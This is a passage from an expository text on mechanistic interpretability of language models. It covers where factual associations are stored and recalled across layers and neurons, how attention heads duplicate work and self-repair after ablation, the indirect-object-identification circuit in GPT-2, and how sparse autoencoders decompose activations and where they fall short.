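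In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where restoring an internal value was enough to bring back the correct answer. They suggested that information about a subject builds up over several MLP layers. They also developed ROME, which edits a model's weights to change its answer. A later method, MEMIT, edits many facts at once.

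*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) tested whether the methods used to locate a fact in a model also identify the best place to edit it. Often they did not. Edits could succeed in places other than those the methods had picked out, so a successful edit is weaker evidence of where a fact is stored than it had seemed.

Editing a layer can change a model's answer even if that layer never held the fact. Suppose that when a prompt is about Merkel, layers 4, 5 and 6 each add 2 to the score of "German", while "English" has a score of 3. Switching off one of these layers lowers "German" from 6 to 4, so the answer doesn't change. Now suppose someone edits layer 10, which contributed nothing to this fact, to add 4 to "English" for the same prompts. "English" then wins by 7 to 6, although layers 4, 5 and 6 still add as much to "German" as before.

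Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had been trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, a process called "unlearning". Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A wrong answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the original fact is gone.

### Which layers one recall needs

Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers. For each model, they took 2,000 prompts with one-token answers that the model gets right from a collection by Meng's group.

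They first found the layer after which the name needs no more processing. They took the residual stream at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer and fed that same vector to every later layer at the name, while the other tokens ran as usual. The cutoff is the earliest layer for which the model still answered "German".

To find out which layers up to that point are needed, they used a second prompt, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", whose answer is "English". Only a chosen set of layers processed Merkel's name, each receiving the output of the chosen layer before it. They filled every skipped layer with values from the Gates prompt. If later tokens depended on a skipped layer's values, they would get information about Gates, and the answer would tend to change.

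The search begins with the name's starting vector and skips as many layers as it can. In an illustration by Hochman and colleagues, feeding the starting vector directly into layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but feeding it into layer 4 still gives "German". The search therefore adds layer 4 to the set and continues from that layer's output, which can go straight to layer 8. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path, because removing any layer from it should stop the model from recalling the fact.

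They then ran the search again and allowed it to go past the point where processing normally ends. This often produced a different path that also gave the right answer. The table shows averages, with layers numbered from 0:

| | Llama, primary path | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary path | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer needed | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Path length, counting the starting vector | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
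| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

In Llama, the name usually needs no processing after about the first six layers, though for some facts it needs 15 or even 20. Nearly all paths contain more than one layer, so a single layer is rarely enough. The gaps between necessary layers are less pronounced in Llama than the paper's title suggests. About five of the first six layers are typically necessary, and only 33.1% of primary paths skip any layer, compared with 78.6% in Qwen.

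The search found an alternative path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could also join the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. They didn't try every combination of layers, so the number of working paths is probably higher.

A model can take these alternative paths when researchers block the usual one, but Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the deeper layers do this work in an ordinary run. The depth of the paths also depends on the test. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own latest vector instead of values from the Gates prompt, the average alternative path in Llama ended at layer 17.73 instead of 13.93. Its length hardly changed, from 9.47 to 8.99. The number of steps that a recall needs is therefore a more reliable result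 than the depth of the alternative path.

Hochman and colleagues also checked whether the vector at the end of a path contains everything that the rest of the model needs. The table shows how often the model failed to give the right answer in four tests:

| Change at the name | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the path ends, use Gates's values | 99.5% | 94.95% | 99.4% | 94.35% |
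| Use the finished vector after the path, Gates's values before | 44.5% | 76.6% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Use the finished vector in path layers and after, Gates's values in skipped layers | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.2% | 64.55% |
| Use the finished vector in every layer | 37.0% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

The first row shows that later tokens need to read the processed name. The second shows that the finished vector alone is often not enough, because later tokens also use the name's vectors from earlier stages. Giving every layer the finished vector still fails in 37% of Llama's cases, so some layers seem to need the name in a less processed form.

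A further test fed Gates's values into one layer of the path at a time but restored that layer's correct output at the name. If the answer survived, the layer was needed only to transform the vector at the name. If not, later tokens had to read the name's vector at that layer. Later tokens had to do so at one or more layers in 50.1% of Llama's primary paths and 80.6% of its alternatives. For Qwen, the figures were 63.8% and 82.4%. Around 15% of all paths needed correct information to pass to later tokens as early as layer 0, before any layer had processed the name. Hochman and colleagues hadn't expected this, because the attribute shouldn't have been available yet.

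One explanation is that part of the lookup happens at later tokens. The first test freezes only the name, while the MLP layers at "is" keep running. When the model answers "German" from a name frozen after layer 4, the frozen vector may already contain "German", or it may contain only enough about Merkel for later layers to retrieve "German" at another position. Hochman and colleagues favor the first reading, which agrees with the three-stage account, but their experiment doesn't rule out the second.

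They conclude that models store factual knowledge across several layers, and that the common picture of a fact stored in a specific MLP layer is misleading. The evidence is stronger for distributed processing than for distributed storage. Each layer in a path includes its attention heads as well as its MLP, so a layer may be necessary because its heads copy information from "Angela" to "Merkel", not because it stores anything about her language. Testing heads and MLP layers separately would show how many of the five or so layers in a typical Llama path contribute knowledge.

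The results also suggest an explanation for the mismatch that Hase's group found. If a recall needs several steps, an edit can succeed by changing any step that the answer depends on, wherever the knowledge is. Redundancy makes the search for a location harder still, as with the six neurons that promote words starting with a vowel. (Attention heads can also take over from one another.)

Hochman and colleagues found no simple rule for which facts need more layers. Some broad attributes, such as a place's continent, needed fewer layers than specific ones, such as a company's headquarters, but the ranking of attributes differed between the two models and between primary and alternative paths.

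### Neurons for a single person or place

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found evidence for a much more local arrangement. They looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one particular entity whatever the prompt says about it. Their prompts kept the entity the same and varied the attribute, as in "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump", whereas Dai's group had varied the wording of a single fact.

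They chose 200 popular entities and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. Each activation was then expressed in standard deviations above or below that neuron's average on 399 general prompts. A neuron's score for an entity is

S = (mean activation)² / standard deviation

where both are taken over the prompts about that entity. A neuron with values of 10 and 12 on two prompts scores 121, while one with values of 20 and 4 scores only 18, although its mean is higher. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model becomes the candidate.

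With only two prompts per entity, a neuron can also get a high score by chance. Values of 2.00 and 2.01 give a score of about 800, and in a model with hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will have values this close by accident. The case for these candidates therefore depends on the experiments that follow.

The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5 of 28. Yona and colleagues multiplied each candidate's activation by numbers down to −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity. On their scale, 1 is normal recall and 0 is recall for an unfamiliar name. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron (number 10,941 in layer 2) by −3 reduced recall of facts about Obama to 0.123, while recall for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test of this kind, which required a substantial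 loss of recall for the right entity without a general breakdown.

Multiplying the neuron's activation by −3 is a larger intervention than an ordinary ablation, which sets it to zero. If a neuron normally adds 5 times its output vector, zeroing it is a change of 5, while multiplying it by −3 gives −15, a change of 20. The result shows that pushing the residual stream away from "Obama" selectively blocks access to facts about him, but not that zeroing the neuron would have the same effect.

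The opposite experiment tested whether the neuron is enough by itself. Yona and colleagues replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave X an average entity's vector. They then activated the original entity's neuron, such as Obama's, at that position. The model had correctly answered 109 of the 262 questions about the 131 entities when given the real name. For those 109, activating the right neuron restored the answer in 63.3% of cases, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for activating another entity's neuron.

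An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens, which is easier than requiring it to be the most likely. Yona and colleagues also chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, the largest of which was far above the neuron's normal value. This makes the result somewhat optimistic, but it can't explain the whole gap, because nine independent tries with a 1.8% chance each would succeed about 15% of the time.

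It is less certain that these neurons represent an entity's identity. One neuron ranked first for most misspellings of "Barack Obama", another for both "FBI" and its full name, and another for "Paris" in several scripts, which supports the idea. But in the published list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at the last token. Some of these neurons may therefore detect a word as much as a person or place, like the neurons that respond to both senses of "bank".

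The evidence is much weaker outside Qwen2.5. The table shows how many of the 200 entities passed the suppression test, and how many of those also passed a test in which researchers activated up to five neurons:

| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

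In Qwen2.5, a single neuron was enough for 74 of the 75. In Llama, the whole procedure worked for only 2.5% of the entities. OLMo's results look better, but suppressing a neuron there also harmed recall about the comparison entity. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 kept the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, so instruction tuning largely preserved the arrangement. Qwen3-8B, from the same family, showed a similar pattern with weaker effects. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain why Qwen2.5 stands out, but they didn't test this.

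### Local access to distributed facts

A model can have one neuron for Merkel and still spread each fact about her over many others. Suppose an early neuron recognizes her name and adds a vector that identifies her to the residual stream. Ten neurons in later layers respond to that vector, and each adds 0.5 to the score of "German", bringing it to 5. The score of "English" is 3. Switching off one of the ten lowers "German" to 4.5, and the model answers "English" only when five are off. Switching off the early neuron stops all ten from responding, along with the neurons that supply her birthplace and her party.

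In this example, the information that Merkel speaks German is in the weights of the ten later neurons, and the early neuron only supplies the signal they respond to. A search for the fact will therefore find many neurons, even though a search for the entity will find only one. Yona and colleagues interpret their entity cells similarly, as access points to facts that may be distributed.

However, the two studies don't show this combination within one model. Hochman and colleagues found redundant paths in Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, where the evidence for entity cells is weak, and they didn't test Qwen2.5. They also placed the vectors from each path into a different prompt and checked whether the model produced the entity's full name. This worked for only 12.9% of primary paths in Llama 3.1 and 9.1% in Qwen3. One might expect a higher share if every recall began by identifying the entity in a clear,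 separate step, although a vector can identify Merkel without enabling the model to spell out her name.

Local access can't work for every entity either. The neuron numbers in Yona and colleagues' list go up to almost 19,000 per layer, so layers 0 to 5 of Qwen2.5-7B have about 114,000 neurons. English Wikipedia alone has articles on millions of people, places and works. A model that knows a large share of them doesn't have enough neurons to give each its own, just as the four-unit local code had no unit left for "seven" and "French", so it needs a distributed code for most of them. Yona and colleagues studied popular entities, which are the most likely to have dedicated neurons.

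Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, and that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. For Merkel's mother tongue, they might include neurons for Germany, the German language and European politicians. Shone and Dunlap describe recall as running through several interpretable paths, which agrees with the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found, and conclude that facts are distributed but still readable.

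This weakens one common argument for why language models are hard to interpret. If a fact depended on a hundred neurons with no recognizable connection to it, a researcher could find them all and still not understand how the model recalls the fact. But a list of neurons that mostly concern Germany or languages explains a good deal. How much it explains depends on how strictly one judges "related", since a neuron for Europe has some connection to very many facts.

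Readable neurons also don't make a fact easy to remove. A neuron for Germany helps the model recall Merkel's language, but it probably also helps with the location of Munich and the currency in Berlin. Switching it off would slightly weaken the model's recall of all these facts and might not change any single answer. The fact about Merkel depends on a combination of many shared neurons, so deleting one neuron can't remove that fact alone.

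Much larger models also appear to store facts that they can't always recall. *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* (Dickson, 2026) describes a study by researchers at Google and the Technion, who estimated that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With more reasoning, the models could recover up to 65% of those facts. A model may therefore answer wrongly even when it has stored the fact. The study compared answers, so it doesn't show whether recall failed when the model was identifying the entity, looking up its attributes or extracting the right one.

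## How attention heads share and duplicate work

In the usual account of factual recall, attention heads gather a person's name at its last token and later carry the right attribute to the end of the prompt. Several heads often share one of these jobs, and when researchers remove one head, others may partly compensate. This makes it hard to measure what a single head contributes.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

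Elhage and colleagues treat choosing where to look and choosing what to copy as two operations that can be studied separately. Leaving aside scaling and position encoding, the query-key operation gives every pair of positions i and j a score

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions. The softmax function turns the scores for position i into attention weights Aᵢⱼ, which the value-output operation uses to compute the head's output:

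output(i) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_OV xⱼ

W_QK is the product of the head's query and key matrices, and W_OV is the product of its value and output matrices.

An attention map shows only the weights A. Researchers once widely used these maps to explain predictions, and Barez and colleagues mention a debate around 2019 over whether attention was enough to explain a model. It isn't, partly because the map leaves out the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on one token and 0.1 on another, and W_OV turns their vectors into outputs of length 0.2 and 6. The first token then adds a vector of length 0.18 to the head's output, while the second, with a tenth of the attention, contributes a vector more than three times as long, at 0.6. The map also doesn't show whether later components use the head's output.

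An attention map can also mislead because the token a head attends to may hold information copied from another token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) studied heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head at "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended strongly to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit. The head at "Ivory" seems to detect places that don't belong together. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

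### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known example of heads sharing a task comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John" in 99.3% of such cases. A simple rule gives the right answer: find all the names, discard the repeated one, and output the other.

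To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one head sends to a chosen later component. They started at the output and worked backwards, and found 26 heads in seven groups:

| Group | Position where it acts | Where it mainly looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | record which name came just before |
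| Duplicate-token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | "to" | the second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to "John" |
| Name movers | "to" | "Mary" | raise the score of "Mary" |
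| Negative name movers | "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | "to" | varies | raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Attention heads duplicate work both within these groups and between them. For example, three heads are name movers and four are S-inhibition heads, and two groups signal that "John" is repeated.

Name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary", so an attention map doesn't distinguish them. Wang and colleagues separated them by calculating what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. For name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For negative name movers, it was among the top five 98% of the time after the sign of their output was reversed. Wang and colleagues speculate that negative name movers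 reduce the loss from confident mistakes, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily.

The circuit accounts for most, but not all, of the behavior. In the full model, the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.56 on average. When the researchers fixed the output of every head outside the circuit at its average, 87% of this difference remained. But when they searched for sets of heads whose removal would expose differences between the circuit and the full model, they found gaps as large as 3.09. Other heads must therefore contribute in ways that the seven groups don't capture. The circuit also relies on MLP layers, which the study left mostly unexplained.

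The explanation did lead to a correct prediction. If the model depends on detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while with an extra sentence about John it was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues believed that the model mainly tracks the position of the first "John", but a later analysis with sparse autoencoders suggests that it instead tracks whether the name came before or after "and".

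### Backup heads and the hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the difference between the two logits fell by only 5%. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, had taken over. Four of them already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. The rest behaved differently, including one that mostly attended to the first "John" and copied that name. Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, which encourages redundancy in a network. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) later examined redundant paths in the same circuit in more detail.

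In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behavior in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla that was trained without dropout. They removed whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 factual prompts. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the answer. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for this behavior, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

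MLP layers also helped to restore the score. Some late MLP layers normally lower the score of the model's top token, and they lower it less when the attention layer that promotes this token is missing. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. (The redundant layer paths that Hochman and colleagues found for facts are a related case.)

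Self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of importance. Suppose head A raises the score of "Mary" by 2, head B can partly replace it, and an MLP neuron lowers the score whenever it is high:

| Component | Intact model | Without A | Without A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| MLP neuron | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Total | 1.7 | 1.1 | −0.1 |

Removing A lowers the total by only 0.6, because B and the neuron make up for 1.4, or 70%, of what A added. A head that adds 0.8 but has no backup would look more important. If removing B alone lowers the total by 0.2, adding the two separate results gives an estimate of 0.8 for A and B together, but removing both lowers the total by 1.8.

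Direct logit attribution would credit A with the full 2.0, which is too high because the neuron cancels 0.4 of what A adds. A's net contribution is closer to 1.6. Using both methods is more informative than using either alone, and a large gap between their results suggests that other components are responding. McGrath and colleagues also ask whether credit for an answer belongs to the component that produces it in the intact model or to those that would produce it if that component were removed, a question neither method can settle.

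### Where the repair comes from

The 70% figure is for whole layers on factual prompts in one model. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) removed single heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the other components overcompensated, so the correct token's score rose after the head was removed. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed percentage to correct an ablation result for self-repair.

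Some self-repair comes from the final normalization rather than from another component taking over. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the normalization divides it by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributed 0.5, and the smaller divisor makes everything else grow by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect makes up perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they regard the number as a rough guide. The effect is a result of the ablation and doesn't show how the model divides its work. Researchers can avoid it by holding the divisor fixed.

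A few neurons often account for much of the repair in the last MLP layer. In the original Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the most helpful neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases tested. These neurons had often been lowering the correct token's score and now lowered it less. But the neurons involved varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of tokens.

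The backup name movers may do more than fill in for missing heads, because Rushing and Nanda report that on more varied text, these heads also move names when the model is intact. They suggest that several heads can respond to the same signal that a name is needed, and that the first to act usually removes that signal. If that head is missing, the signal remains and a later head responds. As evidence, the backup heads began to move names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers usually read.

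This would explain why training produces backups for a failure that never happens in normal use. The idea doesn't seem to apply to every head, since previous-token and induction heads apparently don't get repaired. Rushing and Nanda present it as speculative.

Components in newer models also counteract one another when none have been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, neighboring layers tended to write in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors have equal length, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first added. It cancels almost everything in some directions and strengthens what the first layer wrote in others. MLP layers do most of the canceling.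 The outputs of different attention layers tend to point in similar directions, as one would expect if heads in different layers duplicate some of their work.

Patrawala and colleagues then changed how much of the first layer's output reached the second. Doubling that output made the second layer oppose it more strongly. Removing it often made the second layer write in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair. The two phenomena can't be identical, though, because GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern between neighboring layers.

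### Heads with several roles

Like a neuron, an attention head can have several unrelated roles. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined every head in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic.

Luger and colleagues describe a clear case of one attention head with three roles in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Earlier work had found that this early head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broader sample of text, the same head also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, since the model splits "1776" into "1" and "776". The head's internal activations form a separate cluster for each role. However, when the researchers tried other years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986, and they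 don't explain why it stops there.

Polysemantic heads are less of a problem for the model than polysemantic neurons. A neuron can write only along a single direction, while a head can write in many, up to 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. A head can therefore put line widths and years in different directions, and later components can tell them apart without using other heads' outputs. Luger and colleagues conclude that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, but they haven't determined whether this is true of the line-width head.

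As with neurons, the number of roles a head has depends on how broadly one defines a role. Another head in the same model picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions, and it also finds relevant content when the model classifies sentiment or continues a dialogue. Different features are active in each case, and the head then copies content from wherever it attends. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that these are all one general role, but they have no description of it precise enough to test.

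### Roles spread over several heads

Recalling a fact can depend on several groups of heads, none of which is enough by itself. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found this in a small set of factual prompts and called it the additive motif. Suppose the prompt is "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads might raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, and others might raise the scores of countries:

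| | Italy | Rome | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that respond to "Colosseum" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Heads that respond to "country" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Neither group alone singles out "Italy", but their sum gives it a 79% probability among these three words. A researcher looking for one head that retrieves "Italy" would find only heads that also promote wrong answers.

Each group in this example still has a role that people can understand. Attention superposition would be harder to interpret, because a role would be spread over several heads and might not be visible in any one of them. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it in an 18-layer model. They trained a replacement for an attention layer, made of 100,000 features that could each combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the replacement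 usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret.

Jermyn and colleagues see this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. But simple duplication could explain part of it. If three name movers all copy "Mary", one feature that spans all three heads can describe them, whereas it would take three features if each were restricted to one head. Each head would still be readable by itself. Luger and colleagues, who work at the same company, wrote in May 2026 that they had no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real large language model.

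Claude 3.5 Haiku also shows some evidence of shared work and self-repair. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that copy "Sally" attend to it partly because it is a name and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching on the aunt-or-uncle feature, the model predicted other aunts' names instead. This required intervening on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect. They suspect the hydra effect, since unfrozen heads can start attending to "Sally" when others stop, but they didn't investigate further.

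In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues asked the model whether a banana is yellow. One set of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. Both sets also help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23. Amplifying a single head's output changed the model's answer, and amplifying several had a stronger effect. This shows that each head can influence the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on it. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several of the matching heads may check different aspects of a statement, so heads that look redundant on one question could have different roles on another.

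## Attempts to get readable parts, after training and during it

Researchers have tried to get readable parts by translating a finished model's activations into something clearer and by changing how they train the model. Both approaches also test explanations for why models are hard to read. If the main obstacle is that models store features as overlapping directions, a method that finds those directions should make most of a model clear. Adding a reward for readable parts during training should help if the main obstacle is that ordinary training never rewards them, and any resulting loss in performance would suggest how strongly ordinary training works against readability.

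### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector x from one place in a model, such as the residual stream after some layer, and rewrites it as a sum of learned directions. It first computes a strength for each of its features:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the vector that detects feature i and bᵢ is an offset. It then adds up the features' directions dᵢ in proportion to their strengths, along with a fixed vector c:

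x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

There are usually many more features than x has dimensions. Training minimizes the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the active features, which favors explaining each vector with only a few of them. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this version. Other versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features.

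Neither term measures meaning. The hope is that if the model built x from a few meaningful directions, the cheapest description of x will use the same ones. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give an example with three features in which this goes wrong. Suppose a model has two dimensions. "French" has the first to itself, while "baseball" and "chemistry" share the second as opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1). The table shows what an autoencoder recovers if it has learned all three directions perfectly:

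| True strengths (French, baseball, chemistry) | Activation vector | Recovered strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | (0, 1) | 0, 1, 0 |
| 0.5, 0, 0.8 | (0.5, −0.8) | 0.5, 0, 0.8 |
| 0.5, 1, 0.8 | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |

In the last row, baseball looks weak, chemistry disappears, and French looks like the strongest feature although it is the weakest. The reconstruction is still perfect, because 0.5 of French and 0.2 of baseball add up to exactly (0.5, 0.2). The true strengths add up to 2.3 and the wrong ones to 0.7, so the penalty gives the wrong answer a lower loss.

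Cui and colleagues prove that autoencoders generally recover every feature only when the features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Their proof covers a simplified autoencoder without offsets or a penalty, and it assumes features arranged in the opposite pairs and polygons of the toy models. This example shows that a perfect reconstruction can come from the wrong features. However, the model's own later layers couldn't recover the 1 and the 0.8 from a single 0.2 either, and overlaps in a stream of thousands of dimensions should be much smaller.

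The penalty also distorts features that don't overlap. If a single feature has a true strength of a and a direction of length 1, and the autoencoder gives it a strength of f, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and a feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0. Templeton and colleagues believe that this effect, called shrinkage, significantly harms their own autoencoders.

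### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

By early 2024, sparse autoencoders had produced readable features in small models, but it was unclear whether they would work on a large one. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token.

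Many of these features were much more abstract than anything researchers had found in small models. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid inputs to functions. It did not respond to the same misspelling in ordinary English.

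The team then fixed features at chosen strengths to test whether they affected the model's behavior. With the code-error feature at three times its usual maximum, the model output an error message for a program that had no error. With the feature at a large negative value, the model responded to a program with a bug by giving the output that the correct program would have produced. A feature for functions that add numbers made the model treat a multiplication as an addition and answer 3 instead of 2 for the inputs 1 and 2.

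These interventions are good evidence that the directions can cause the behavior their labels suggest, but weaker evidence about how the model normally uses those directions, because the interventions often used strengths far outside the normal range. To make the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, the team set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation.

Another experiment examined features at their ordinary strengths. The model read "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", and the team measured how much each active feature pushed the prediction toward "sad" over "happy". The two most influential features were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. When the team instead ranked features by activation, leaving out those that fire on the start of the text, the feature for wanting to be alone again came first, but the next were features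 for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". A list of the most active features can therefore miss some that matter for the answer.

The team also compared 100 random features with 100 random neurons, and the features scored clearly higher on automated measures of interpretability. For 82% of the features they tested, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. This is weaker evidence for replacing neurons with learned directions than it seemed at the time, because the correlation counts weak activations as well as strong ones, and a neuron with different functions at its two poles would only partly match a feature for either function.

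### What the reconstruction leaves out

The three autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. To test whether the unexplained part matters, researchers replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure the loss.

How much damage an autoencoder appears to do depends on the measure. Papers often report the "loss recovered", which compares the damage from the autoencoder with the damage from deleting the activations altogether. Suppose the original loss is 2 nats, the loss with the autoencoder is 3, and the loss after deletion is 13. The autoencoder then recovers 10 of 11 nats, or 91%. Deleting the whole residual stream does so much damage that even a poor autoencoder can score highly. A language model with a loss of 3 is far worse than one with a loss of 2. Even 0.3 nats is roughly the difference between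 the Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters.

A more informative scale is the training compute an ordinary model would need to reach the degraded loss. In 2024, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When its reconstructions replaced the activations at just one point in the network, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of the compute. Studying a circuit requires replacing activations at several layers at once, which may raise the loss further.

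The conversion is approximate, because it is hard to find the right curve relating compute to loss for a given model. It also doesn't show which abilities suffer. A model could lose a little accuracy everywhere or fail completely on some rare kinds of text, and the difference matters a great deal to someone using the autoencoder to look for dangerous behavior.

Part of the gap is easy to close. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that a brief extra round of training, which also rewards the autoencoder for preserving the model's predictions, narrows the gap significantly. Researchers can also fine-tune the language model itself to work better with the autoencoder's output. This lowers the loss, but the model they then interpret is no longer quite the one they wanted to understand.

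Larger autoencoders also reduce the error, but perhaps not to zero. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that the curve that best fits error against size levels off at a constant, and that larger autoencoders mostly fail on the same contexts as smaller ones. If the missing part consisted only of rare features, larger autoencoders should keep capturing more of them. A constant error would make more sense if some of what the model computes isn't a sum of a few directions. But the constant comes from fitting a curve to autoencoders of limited size, so it could also reflect how researchers train them.

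### Features that depend on the size of the autoencoder

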